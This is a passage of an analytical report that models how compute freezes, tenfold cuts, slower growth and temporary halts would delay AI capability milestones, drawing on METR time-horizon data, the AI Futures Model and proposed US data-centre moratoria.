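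If ρ is in Davidson's range, compute makes little difference until AI has increased research labour by about five orders of magnitude. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. This estimate rests on his judgement about a formula that nobody has tested that far beyond the data.

Direct evidence on ρ is scarce. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labour can replace experiment compute in AI research, using changes in the relative price of the two. Their results are mixed, and Cunningham and colleagues describe them as inconclusive. The estimate is difficult partly because nobody knows whether experiments must grow with training runs.

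Even the pessimistic manufacturing value would shorten the delay from a hardware ceiling. If AI researchers made progress six times as fast once compute stopped growing, every wait under the idea-production law would be one-sixth as long, and a hundredfold gain would take two years instead of 12. The ceiling would still cause a delay, because developers without one would have the same AI researchers and more chips, but the delay would be much shorter in calendar years.

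#### How strong the feedback already is

AI systems can speed up algorithmic progress without completely replacing researchers. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to help for this progress to accelerate without any growth in chips or staff. Progress then depends on a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, which speeds up research on algorithms.

The calculation multiplies three numbers. The first is the return to research, which is the growth of algorithms divided by the growth of research inputs. Both grow about 3x a year, so the return is about 1. The second is the capability gained from better algorithms, estimated at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for every 2.7-fold gain in effective compute. The third is the increase in research productivity from each additional point. Progress accelerates only if the product is above 1, so each point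 has to make research at least 15% more productive.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Even if all of that gain came from those 16 points, productivity would have risen only 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high. A survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4x to 2x, or 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

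A feedback loop at exactly the 15% threshold would offset the growing difficulty of ideas, so algorithms would keep improving at a constant rate on frozen hardware, as the constant-rate formula assumes. A weaker loop offsets only part of that difficulty. At 9% a point, the loop has about 60% of the required strength, which lowers b from 0.4 to 0.16. A hundredfold gain on frozen compute then takes about six years, compared with four at a constant rate and 12 without feedback.

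The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms improve 10x a year instead of 3x, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimate based on Anthropic's engineers. If many gains depend on scale, the loop is weaker on frozen hardware than the calculation assumes. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls the effect of more capable models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link and doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

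#### What the developers report

AI developers' own measures of how much AI contributes to their work have risen quickly. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merge about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

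OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

The companies have an interest in reporting impressive numbers, but Epoch AI's *AI software progress* provides a partial outside check. Contributors to the code of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, merged very-high-effort work on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. This is evidence of a real increase in output on at least one project, but more code doesn't necessarily mean better algorithms, so it is weak evidence of how much faster training methods improve.

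AI systems that do research run on chips, so under a hardware ceiling, a company with a fixed stock has to take those chips from experiments, training or customers. Spending $600 a day per human researcher would rent about 12 chips around the clock at $2 per chip-hour.

Tests suggest that AI agents working alone soon run out of improvements they can find. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. In METR's tests on NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible, agents found cheap improvements at first but stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. A one-time burst of easy gains would bring some capabilities sooner, but progress would still slow under a hardware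 ceiling.

How much automated researchers shorten the delay from a ceiling also depends on the target capability. If the target is an AI system that can do research on its own, developers have to reach it with human researchers and partly useful assistants, and limited compute for experiments slows them most of the way. If the target is a much more capable system, they would have automated researchers for the last part of the work. A ceiling low enough to constrain progress before research is automated could therefore add many years, while one that constrains it only afterwards might add only months.

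## How long is the delay if compute keeps growing, but more slowly?

Tighter budgets and longer lead times would probably slow compute growth well before anything stops it. Whitfill and colleagues modelled such a slowdown and concluded that AI progress slows in proportion to compute growth, so halving compute growth doubles the wait for every later capability. They measure progress by time horizon instead of effective compute, which makes their result easier to check against real models.

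### METR's time horizon

METR gives AI agents 228 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people doing most of them. Joel Becker, one of the paper's authors, said on the podcast Latent Space that an easy task is to identify which of four files contains the passwords, while the longest tasks take people 20 to 30 hours. METR runs each agent about six times per task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

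*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The 80% horizon followed a similar trend but was roughly a fifth as long. In January, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

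A time horizon measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. The tasks are also tidier than the work in most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, without an experienced employee's background knowledge. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extrapolates METR's trend, counts a working month as 167 hours. An agent with a one-month horizon could do half of the self-contained tasks of that length, which is easier than replacing an employee for a month.

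### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill and colleagues assume that a model's horizon depends only on its effective training compute. Suppose the relationship is a power law, so that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If c is the growth rate of training compute and a that of algorithms, the horizon grows at the rate

y = r(c + a),

where r is a constant. Under the idea-production law, a settles at q/b times the growth rate of experiment compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute, both grow at the rate c, and

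y = r(1 + q/b)c.

Everything in front of c is constant, so halving c halves y.

The case for a constant r is historical. Horizons grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, and so did OpenAI's research compute, which was reconstructed from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates. If y and c were both constant, r(1 + q/b) must have been constant too. But the ratio of any two steady growth rates is constant, whether or not one quantity causes the other to grow. The claim that compute growth caused horizon growth therefore depends on the assumptions about horizons and algorithms.

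Under those assumptions, a slowdown causes a much longer delay. In the worked example, the target was a millionfold increase in effective compute, which took 5.1 years without a ceiling. If compute growth halved today and algorithms kept improving 3x a year, reaching the target would take 7.3 years. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, it would take 10.2 years, and the delay would rise from 2.2 years to 5.1.

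### The Llama and Qwen test

A power law also implies that if models share the same algorithms and differ only in size, plotting their horizons against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line. The slope should be the same for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes.

They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. For Qwen, they inferred horizons from benchmark scores. The method, from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), estimates how long people need for each question and finds the horizon that would produce the model's average score. It assumes that success falls with task length at the same rate for every model, and it can be badly wrong when a model's horizon is far from the typical length of the benchmark's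 questions.

The test has 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. A single slope explains most of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, with an R-squared of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The line flattens at the top, possibly because Meta trained its Llama models on the same text regardless of size, leaving the largest with too little data. To adjust for this, the paper replaces each model's actual compute with the least that could have reached the same training loss. This raises the R-squared to 0.949 but leaves some flattening. The adjusted slope gives the 2.8x longer horizon per tenfold increase in compute.

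This is reasonable support for a power law, but it comes from only two families, and the authors don't consider it decisive. It also tests only one part of the theory, because comparing models that share the same algorithms can't show whether new algorithms arrive more slowly when experiment compute grows more slowly.

A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, compares models from different years and finds that horizons get 5x longer for each tenfold increase in training compute, or 3.2x when only four GPT models are compared. As the post acknowledges, these figures mix the effects of compute and better algorithms. The two growth trends would produce a figure close to 5x even if compute had no effect on horizons. If horizons grow 3.3x a year and training compute grows 5x a year, horizons grow 5.5x in the time compute takes to grow tenfold. Release date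 predicted horizons better than compute did.

### The forecast

To project future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that chips would keep getting cheaper at the 2018–2025 rate. On this path, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

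| Target | Delay in years |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 |

One-month tasks at 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Harder targets are delayed more because developers do more of the work towards them after the slowdown begins. If the old trend would have needed u more years from that point, and f is the slowdown factor, then

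delay = (f − 1)u.

At seven months per doubling, the old trend takes 14 months to go from one-week tasks to one-month tasks, and another 16 months to raise reliability on one-month tasks from 50% to 80%. In the forecast, the first step adds two years to the delay and the second adds three. That implies progress at about a third of the old rate, with horizons doubling roughly every 20 months.

In the paper's data, OpenAI's compute had been growing about as fast as horizons, roughly 3.3x a year. A slowdown factor of three would reduce this to about 1.5x a year, close to what cheaper chips would provide on a constant budget. The forecast therefore resembles the earlier spending-limit examples, except that algorithmic progress slows too.

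A web tool released with the paper converts any path of spending or compute into a path for horizons. The delay depends heavily on when the slowdown starts. With a slowdown factor of three, each extra year of fast compute growth removes two years of delay, so a slowdown that began two years later would cause no delay for one-month tasks at 50% reliability. A later start is plausible, given how fast spending has grown since 2025.

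### How quickly algorithms would slow down

The forecast assumes that algorithmic progress slows at the same moment as compute growth. Under the idea-production law, algorithmic progress would slow gradually, because a slower supply of experiments takes time to have its full effect. Half of this adjustment is estimated to take months, or slightly longer during a slowdown, and the forecast leaves the lag out.

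That seems too short. The speed of adjustment depends on the growth rate of experiment compute multiplied by q, the return to that compute. If q is 0.4, the survey value, half of the adjustment takes about a year and a half when compute grows 3.3x a year, and more than four years when it grows 1.5x. If compute and algorithms had been growing equally fast before the slowdown, accounting for the adjustment reduces the estimated delay for one-month tasks at 50% reliability from four years to about two. Even if q were 1, the delay would be less than three years.

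Diminishing returns would instead lengthen the delay. When Whitfill and colleagues fit a curve rather than a straight line to the Llama and Qwen data, the R-squared rises to 0.972 and each further increase in compute lengthens horizons less. The delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability then grows from two years to seven. A slight bend in 30 data points is weak evidence for such a large change, especially since it may partly reflect how Meta trained Llama.

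Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6x a year while compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

A company could also give training a larger share of its compute. The authors argue that ignoring this causes little error if the shares stay constant or if training and experiments each take about half. But in their calculation with diminishing returns, they assume training takes only a tenth. Their estimates imply that raising the share from a tenth to a half would eventually give a one-time 2.9x gain in effective compute, even with fewer experiments. That would make horizons about 1.6 times as long, saving five months on the old trend or more than a year after the slowdown.

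### Faster growth since 2024

The seven-month trend no longer describes recent models. METR's January 2026 update includes more long tasks and finds much faster growth in the later years. The last two columns of the table extend each trend from Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon and assume that the 80% horizon is a fifth as long.

| Trend since | Doubling time in days | Horizon growth a year | One-month tasks at 50% | One-month tasks at 80% |
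|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 3.6x | Mid-2028 | Late 2029 |
| 2023 | 131 | 6.9x | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| 2024 | 89 | 17x | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |

If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, compute growth should have sped up as well. OpenAI's compute and horizons grew at about the same rate in the paper's data, so horizon growth of 17x a year would require compute growth of roughly 17x a year. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute at only about 5x a year, the same as Epoch AI's estimate for the whole period since 2020. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose only 1.8x from 2024 to 2025, or about 2.7x after allowing for cheaper chips.

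Algorithms would have to improve about 100x a year to account for the difference. That is the rate needed for an 89-day doubling time, with compute growing 5x a year and the slope from the Llama and Qwen test. The more plausible estimates for leading developers range from 3x to 10x. Either the slope is steeper for recent models, or those models have improved less than their horizons suggest.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) provides some support for the second explanation. It reanalyses METR's data without assuming that tasks get harder for AI at a constant rate as human time increases. It finds that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range around 2024, when measured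 growth sped up.

But this can't explain all of the acceleration. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already above the range in February 2025, and nine months later Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon more than five times as long. That implies a doubling time of less than four months, although the wide confidence intervals make a comparison of two models imprecise. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with METR's older set, and METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of at least eight hours in its newer set.

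Compute for running models may explain another part. The OpenAI series counts training and experiments, but reasoning models also use more computation when they answer. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* leaves open how much this extra computation has contributed to recent progress. It points out that costs also rise because models are doing longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. Only an increase relative to the human cost would mean that developers are getting better performance by using more computation.

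Developers also began spending much more of their training compute on reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. A comment on the forum post predicted that old trends would become poor guides as this spending caught up with spending on ordinary training, and that the new trend would be visible only in 2026 and 2027. If the shift produced a one-time gain, horizon growth may become proportional to compute growth again, but from a higher level.

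Becker said on Latent Space that he had believed in the seven-month trend and that recent models were partly falsifying it. He wasn't sure whether the change came from the difficulty of the tasks or from the models' underlying capability. More measurements may not settle this soon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls its expanded set of tasks nearly saturated. The public chart ends with Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026 with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forum post by a METR employee, the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, so even a horizon of about 16 hours would have been ahead of it.

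The delay for nearby targets is much shorter if progress follows the faster trend since 2023. One-month tasks at 50% reliability would then arrive before compute growth slows, so the four-year delay disappears. Year-long tasks, at 2,000 hours, would arrive in late 2028 without a slowdown. If progress slowed by the same factor of three at the start of 2028, they would arrive about two years later. The slowdown factor would also be smaller if the recent gains came from sources that don't depend on compute and can continue.

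### Other developers and automated research

OpenAI's projections may not describe the leading models, since other developers could keep expanding if OpenAI slowed down. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in METR's January estimates. Becker thinks the same reasoning applies to the whole industry, but he agreed that bankruptcies and mergers could change the result. If surviving companies took over a failed competitor's chips, their compute could keep growing after growth in the industry's total had slowed.

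The model also rules out rapid progress from automated research, because its idea-production law leaves out researchers. Becker (2025), in *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, considers proportional growth a reasonable default only while AI needs more hardware to drive its own progress.

This assumption is weakest for targets with the longest delays. With a seven-year delay, agents don't complete one-month tasks at 80% reliability until the late 2030s, while agents that complete half of week-long tasks arrive around 2030. Those earlier agents would have years to speed up research on algorithms. But Becker doubts that long horizons alone would mean full automation. He said even a one-year horizon would leave him uncertain, because automating 90% of the work isn't enough if people still have to do the rest, including replacing failed chips and fixing the cooling in data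 centres.

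## How long is the delay if compute is frozen or cut?

If progress stayed proportional to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a lasting freeze would eventually stop time horizons from growing. But their model leaves out researchers. The AI Futures Project, whose survey supplied the value of 0.4 for the return to experiment compute, has built a model that includes both human and AI researchers. In that model, algorithms keep improving on the chips developers already have. In 2026 the project used this model to estimate the effects of a freeze and of a tenfold cut in compute.

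### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts a series of milestones. The first is Automated Coder, when AI can do all of a developer's coding work. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says a company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The last milestone is superintelligence, when AI beats the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the margin by which those humans beat the median professional.

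The model divides a developer's compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and AI coders. Effective compute determines how many coding tasks AI can do. Human and AI coders write the code for experiments, and experiment compute limits how many they can run. Research effort is the resulting rate of experiments multiplied by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Research effort improves algorithms according to the idea-production law, and better algorithms raise effective compute.

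How much a freeze matters late in this process depends largely on research taste. With co-author Eli Lifland's parameters, 38% of simulations reach a point where better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed quicker than the last, even on fixed compute. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. In some simulations, progress fades until developers get more compute, so a permanent freeze would prevent superintelligence.

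The AI Futures Model's developers warn that only some of its parameters come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. One of the least certain is b, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. In METR's simplified version of the model, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), b is one of the two parameters that delay automation most.

### Freezing compute in 2027 or 2029

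The freeze runs tested a guess that about half of algorithmic progress depends on growing hardware, and that ending compute growth would therefore slow AI progress to about a quarter of its speed. One of the model's developers ran them with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's parameters, stopping the growth of both training and experiment compute.

| Compute growth stops | Automated Coder arrives | Delay in years | Years from there to superintelligence |
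|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Early 2030 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 1 | 4 |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | 9 | Well over 5 |

Freezing compute in 2027 increases the remaining time from 3.2 years to about 12 or 13, which matches the guess. Freezing it in 2029 adds only one year.

A freeze stops compute from growing but leaves developers every chip they have. At first, they can run as many experiments as before, so algorithms improve at the usual rate. They lose only the contribution of additional training compute, which under the guess is about half of progress. At half speed, a target 1.2 years away takes 2.4 years, close to the 2.2 years in the 2029 run. Over a longer period, algorithms also improve more slowly, because developers can't run the extra experiments that more compute would have allowed. If algorithms improve at half their usual rate on average, overall progress falls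 to a quarter of its usual speed, and a target 3.2 years away takes almost 13 years.

The developer also worked out by hand why algorithmic progress might slow by half. Experiment compute now grows about 3x a year, and the model projects that this will slow to 2x by 2030, while growth in human labour slows from 2x to 1.5x. The developer used the survey value for the return to experiment compute and guessed that 100 times as much human labour might triple research effort. At these rates, compute adds 32% to 55% to research effort each year and labour adds 10% to 18%, so compute accounts for about 70% of the growth. Without growth in compute, algorithmic progress eventually falls to 30% of its normal rate.

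Algorithmic progress slows gradually. With the middle value of each range, the idea-production law predicts that algorithms improve at 63% of their normal rate two years after the freeze and 34% after 12 years. The average over those 12 years is 49%, which is consistent with the hand calculation.

This estimate ignores automation, which could lengthen or shorten the delay. AI coders make labour a larger source of growth, so the loss of compute matters less. But they also produce code faster than the company can run experiments, and in the model even unlimited coding labour raises research effort at most 15-fold. The developer thought these effects might roughly cancel.

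A late freeze delays superintelligence more than it delays Automated Coder. In the 2029 run, superintelligence arrives around early 2035 instead of mid-2031, almost four years late, because the freeze continues while AI takes over research. The true delay is probably somewhat larger, because the model doesn't let AI speed up research on chips. That speedup would mainly help developers who could still expand their compute.

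### What newer forecasts do to these dates

The delay in these runs depends heavily on how far away Automated Coder is when the freeze begins. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A freeze at the start of 2027 would then come a year and a half before the milestone, making it more like the old 2029 run than the old 2027 run. If the remaining time stretched by the same factor as in the 2029 run, the delay would be a little over a year. If algorithms slowed as in the hand calculation, with no help from AI, the delay would be about three years. With these newer dates, one to three years seems a better estimate than nine.

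The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines slightly again in a later update, which also gives a way to check the date of Automated Coder using how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo puts the speed-up at 2x today and 20x at Automated Coder, and he assumes that the part above 1x doubles every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, so Automated Coder would arrive around spring 2028.

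His starting point could be much too high. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound, based on a METR study, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an internal survey. From 1.04x, the same trend would take 44 months and reach Automated Coder around spring 2030, the same date as in the original freeze runs, and a freeze in 2027 could again cause a delay of most of a decade. The delay from an early freeze therefore depends on how useful AI already is to the people building it, and surveys and experiments disagree on this.

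The compute projections are also out of date. The project hasn't changed them since December 2025, and one of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, now expects more capital spending than he did then. A freeze would take more away from developers if their compute would otherwise have grown faster.

### Cutting compute to a tenth

The earlier figure of 17 months for a tenfold cut covers only a one-time loss. A company left with a tenth of its compute also makes slower progress for as long as the cut lasts.

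One of the AI Futures Model's developers estimated how much a cut in research compute would slow progress. The cut reduces the chips used for experiments, running AI researchers and final training runs in the same proportion. In the median simulation, the company takes about six times as long to get from one capability to another, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8 times. With median parameters, the factor stays between 5.2 and about 6 whatever the company's capability when the cut happens. It falls to about 5 if the cut comes two years before Automated Coder, when human researchers still do more of the work.

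These factors compare a company whose compute is cut tenfold with one whose compute is frozen at the same moment. The slowdown is much greater when compared with a company that keeps growing. In the 2029 freeze run, reaching Automated Coder takes 2.2 years instead of 1.2. A tenfold cut at that date would take five times as long as the freeze, or 11 years, moving the milestone from early 2030 to about 2040. This estimate is rough because the freeze run probably used an older version of the model.

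The delay also depends on when the cut happens. In a separate calculation with the project's software equations, a military strike that destroyed 90% of the leading laboratory's compute and damaged the chip supply chain delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years. The delay was only six months if the strike came shortly before the laboratory finished training the system.

#### The stock and the flow

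The original AI Futures Model, Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE all multiply the training compute a developer has accumulated by the current level of algorithms. A cut reduces the FLOP a developer can use each year, not the total it has already accumulated. To put a cut into such a model, a forecaster has to convert it into a change in accumulated compute, and both obvious ways of doing this give the wrong answer.

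Dividing the stock by ten would exaggerate the slowdown. Capability in the forecast would drop by an order of magnitude overnight, as if the company had deleted its best model and had to retrain on a smaller budget. The company would actually keep that model, and could train it further and use it for research.

Alternatively, the forecaster could keep the existing stock and let it grow more slowly. This assumes that each new algorithm improves everything the company has ever trained, including runs it finished years ago. Capability then rises almost as fast as algorithms improve, and a tenfold cut in compute slows progress by only about half. This overstates the company's progress, because a better algorithm doesn't help until the company trains with it. Suppose the company does 10²⁷ FLOP of training a year and discovers a method that makes each FLOP as effective as ten were before. Adding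 10²⁸ effective FLOP takes one year with all of its compute and ten years with a tenth of it.

The newer version of the model avoids the problem by applying each algorithm only to the FLOP that a company spends after discovering it. The AI Futures Project made this change partly to study policies that reduce compute. The change also makes very fast progress less likely when nobody restricts compute, because developers need time to train with each improvement.

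#### The slowdown factor

Let T be the FLOP a company spends on training each year, A its algorithmic level, and C its capability, measured as the effective compute it has accumulated. Each year adds TA to C, so capability grows at the rate

p = TA / C.

A tenfold cut in T immediately lowers p tenfold. The gap between the two companies then narrows, because the one with less compute keeps finding better algorithms while its capability hardly changes. Eventually p settles at a constant multiple of g, the rate at which algorithms improve. If compute stays flat, the multiple is 1 + b for both companies.

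R is the factor by which the cut reduces compute, and f is the slowdown factor. When the smaller company reaches a given capability, its training flow is T/R and its capability is growing f times more slowly than the larger company's was at that capability. The equation for p then implies that its algorithms are R/f times as good as the larger company's were. The smaller company took longer to reach this capability and used better algorithms to make up for less training.

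The idea-production law, in which g is proportional to E^q / A^b, supplies the other half of the calculation. Cutting experiment compute E by a factor of R slows algorithms by R^q. Having better algorithms at the same capability slows them by a further (R/f)^b, because the company has already used up more of the easy ideas. Together,

f = R^q × (R/f)^b,

which gives

f = R^((q + b)/(1 + b)).

If b is close to zero, ideas don't get harder to find, and f equals R^q, the fall in research effort. If b is very large, neither company can improve its algorithms much, so capability depends on the amount of training, and f equals R.

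The next table gives the slowdown from a tenfold cut with q at 0.4 and at 0.65. The survey value is 0.4, and 0.65 is the return to experiment compute in the AI Futures Model when coding labour is unlimited and only the supply of experiments limits research.

| Value of b | Slowdown if q is 0.4 | Slowdown if q is 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2.5x | 4.5x |
| 0.19 | 3.1x | 5.1x |
| 0.4 | 3.7x | 5.6x |
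| 1.7 | 6.0x | 7.4x |
| Very large | 10x | 10x |

If q is 0.4, a 6x slowdown requires b to be 1.7, far above the 0.19 to 0.4 implied by past growth in algorithms and experiment compute. If q is 0.65, b only needs to be about 0.6. The median estimate therefore fits today less well than it fits a period in which AI does most of the coding. That would also explain why an earlier cut has a smaller effect in the simulations.

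The formula works for cuts of other sizes. With q at 0.4 and b between 0.4 and 1.7, halving a company's compute makes progress 1.5 to 1.7 times slower, and a hundredfold cut makes it 14 to 36 times slower.

The formula underestimates the slowdown for nearby capabilities, because the gap between the companies takes time to narrow. Suppose training compute has been growing 5x a year, algorithms have been improving 3x a year, and q and b are both 0.4. With no AI researchers and no change in staff, the times are as follows.

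| Gain in effective compute | Years if growth continues | Years after a freeze | Years after a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 0.9 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| 100x | 1.7 | 5.0 | 21 |

The first tenfold gain takes 5.2 times as long under the cut as under the freeze, and the hundredfold gain takes 4.3 times as long. The factor approaches 3.7 only for much more distant targets.

The delays in the freeze column look short compared with the 12 years that algorithms alone needed for a hundredfold gain on frozen compute, because the company keeps training. If its effective compute has been growing 15x a year, it has done more than 90% of its effective training in the past year. Another year at the frozen rate then multiplies the total by 3.7, even if algorithms don't improve. Real companies could get this gain only if they could keep training the same model.

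#### Restricting training or experiments

A regulator might limit training and leave experiments alone, or the reverse. If a restriction cuts the two by different amounts, the same derivation gives

f = (R₁^q × R₂^b)^(1/(1 + b)),

where R₁ is the cut to experiments and R₂ the cut to training. With q and b both at 0.4, cutting only one of them tenfold makes progress 1.9 times slower, whichever it is. With b at 1.7, a cut to training slows progress 4.3 times and a cut to experiments only 1.4 times. If ideas get harder to find quickly, a limit on training therefore achieves most of what a limit on all research compute would.

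This assumes that a regulator can tell training from experiments. A company could label part of a training run as research, and would have a strong incentive to do so.

#### Simplifications

The estimate assumes that all of a company's training is a single continuous run. Real developers sometimes start from scratch, for example when they adopt a new architecture, and rebuilding capability takes much longer with a tenth of the compute. A real cut would therefore probably slow progress somewhat more than estimated.

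The slowdown factor would be the same if that company protected its most valuable work instead of reducing every use of research compute in the same proportion. In the formula, the best split between training and experiments is b to q however much compute a company has, so a company that hadn't suffered a cut would gain just as much by moving to that split.

The estimate leaves out the chips that serve customers. Suppose a tenfold cut applied to all the compute of a company that uses two thirds of it for research, as Anthropic roughly does. The company could stop serving customers and use all its remaining chips for research. Its research compute would then fall 6.7-fold instead of tenfold, and a 6x slowdown would become about 4.4x. But the company would lose its revenue, so it could do this only with support from rich backers or a government.

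Most of the uncertainty in the 3.5x to 8x range comes from the current rate of algorithmic progress. A faster rate implies a lower b, so raising the rate from 3x to 10x a year lowers the slowdown from 3.7x to 3.1x when q is 0.4. The other main parameter is the return to experiment compute.

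## Does the delay last if the ceiling is temporary?

The freezes and cuts modelled so far are permanent, but a legislature can repeal a legal limit and a treaty can expire. Whether the delay outlasts the limit depends mostly on whether developers keep accumulating chips while the limit is in force.

### Halting hardware or halting training

Suppose a law stops all growth in compute for P years, after which compute grows at its old rate from the level where it stopped. Algorithms keep improving at the rate a throughout. At a time t, counted from the start of the halt and later than P, effective compute has grown by

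at + c(t − P)

orders of magnitude, compared with (c + a)t if there had been no halt. Setting each expression equal to the target D, solving for t and subtracting gives

delay = cP / (c + a).

If training compute normally grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, a three-year halt in compute growth delays AI timelines by 3 × log(5)/log(15), or 1.8 years. The delay is shorter than the halt because algorithms keep improving during it. The delay is the same for every target reached after the halt, whereas the delay from a permanent ceiling grows the further away the target is. Each extra year of halt adds about seven months.

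Now suppose the law holds training runs at today's size for three years but lets companies keep buying chips. When it ends, a developer can train with 125 times as much compute and algorithms that are 27 times as efficient. Its effective compute is then 3,375 times today's, the same as it would have been without the law. A target that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute arrives about five months late, and one that needs more than 3,375 times arrives on schedule. In practice a small delay would remain, because engineers would need time to learn to run much larger systems.

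If the law also stopped research on algorithms, algorithms would fall three years behind while chips accumulated, and the lasting delay would be aP/(c + a), or 1.2 years.

| What stops for three years | What continues | Lasting delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | Algorithms | 1.8 |
| Growth in training runs | Chips and algorithms | About 0 |
| Growth in training runs, and algorithmic research | Chips | 1.2 |
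| All three | Nothing | 3.0 |

The 1.8-year estimate is probably too low, because a hardware halt also freezes the compute available for experiments. Under the idea-production law, with q and b at 0.4 and experiment compute previously growing 3x a year, algorithms improve about 8x during the halt instead of 27x. A target that developers reach just as the halt ends is 2.2 years late, and one they reach five years afterwards is 2.9 years late. The delay approaches three years for later targets, since experiment compute stays three years behind where it would have been. This calculation leaves out researchers, so the true delay is probably between 1.8 and 3 years.

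A halt on installing chips has a weaker effect than a halt on making them. Factories could keep making chips, and companies could store them or send them abroad. Even if nobody stored any, chip designs would keep improving. If price-performance rose 1.4x a year during the halt and spending then resumed at its old level, the lasting delay would fall from 1.8 years to 1.4.

### American data-centre moratoria

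The moratoria that American politicians proposed or imposed in 2026 restrict the building of data centres but not the training of AI models. The broadest is Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill that would ban building or upgrading AI data centres from the day it became law. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers.

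The bill sets no end date for its moratorium. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, sharing the economic gains with workers and protecting communities near data centres. One of those laws would also have to state that it ends the moratorium. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws, and the export ban would continue after the moratorium ended. Companies could still train on every chip they had already installed, so the moratorium would halt new hardware rather than training.

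Congress probably won't pass the AI data center moratorium bill soon. An Associated Press report published by WRTV in March, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

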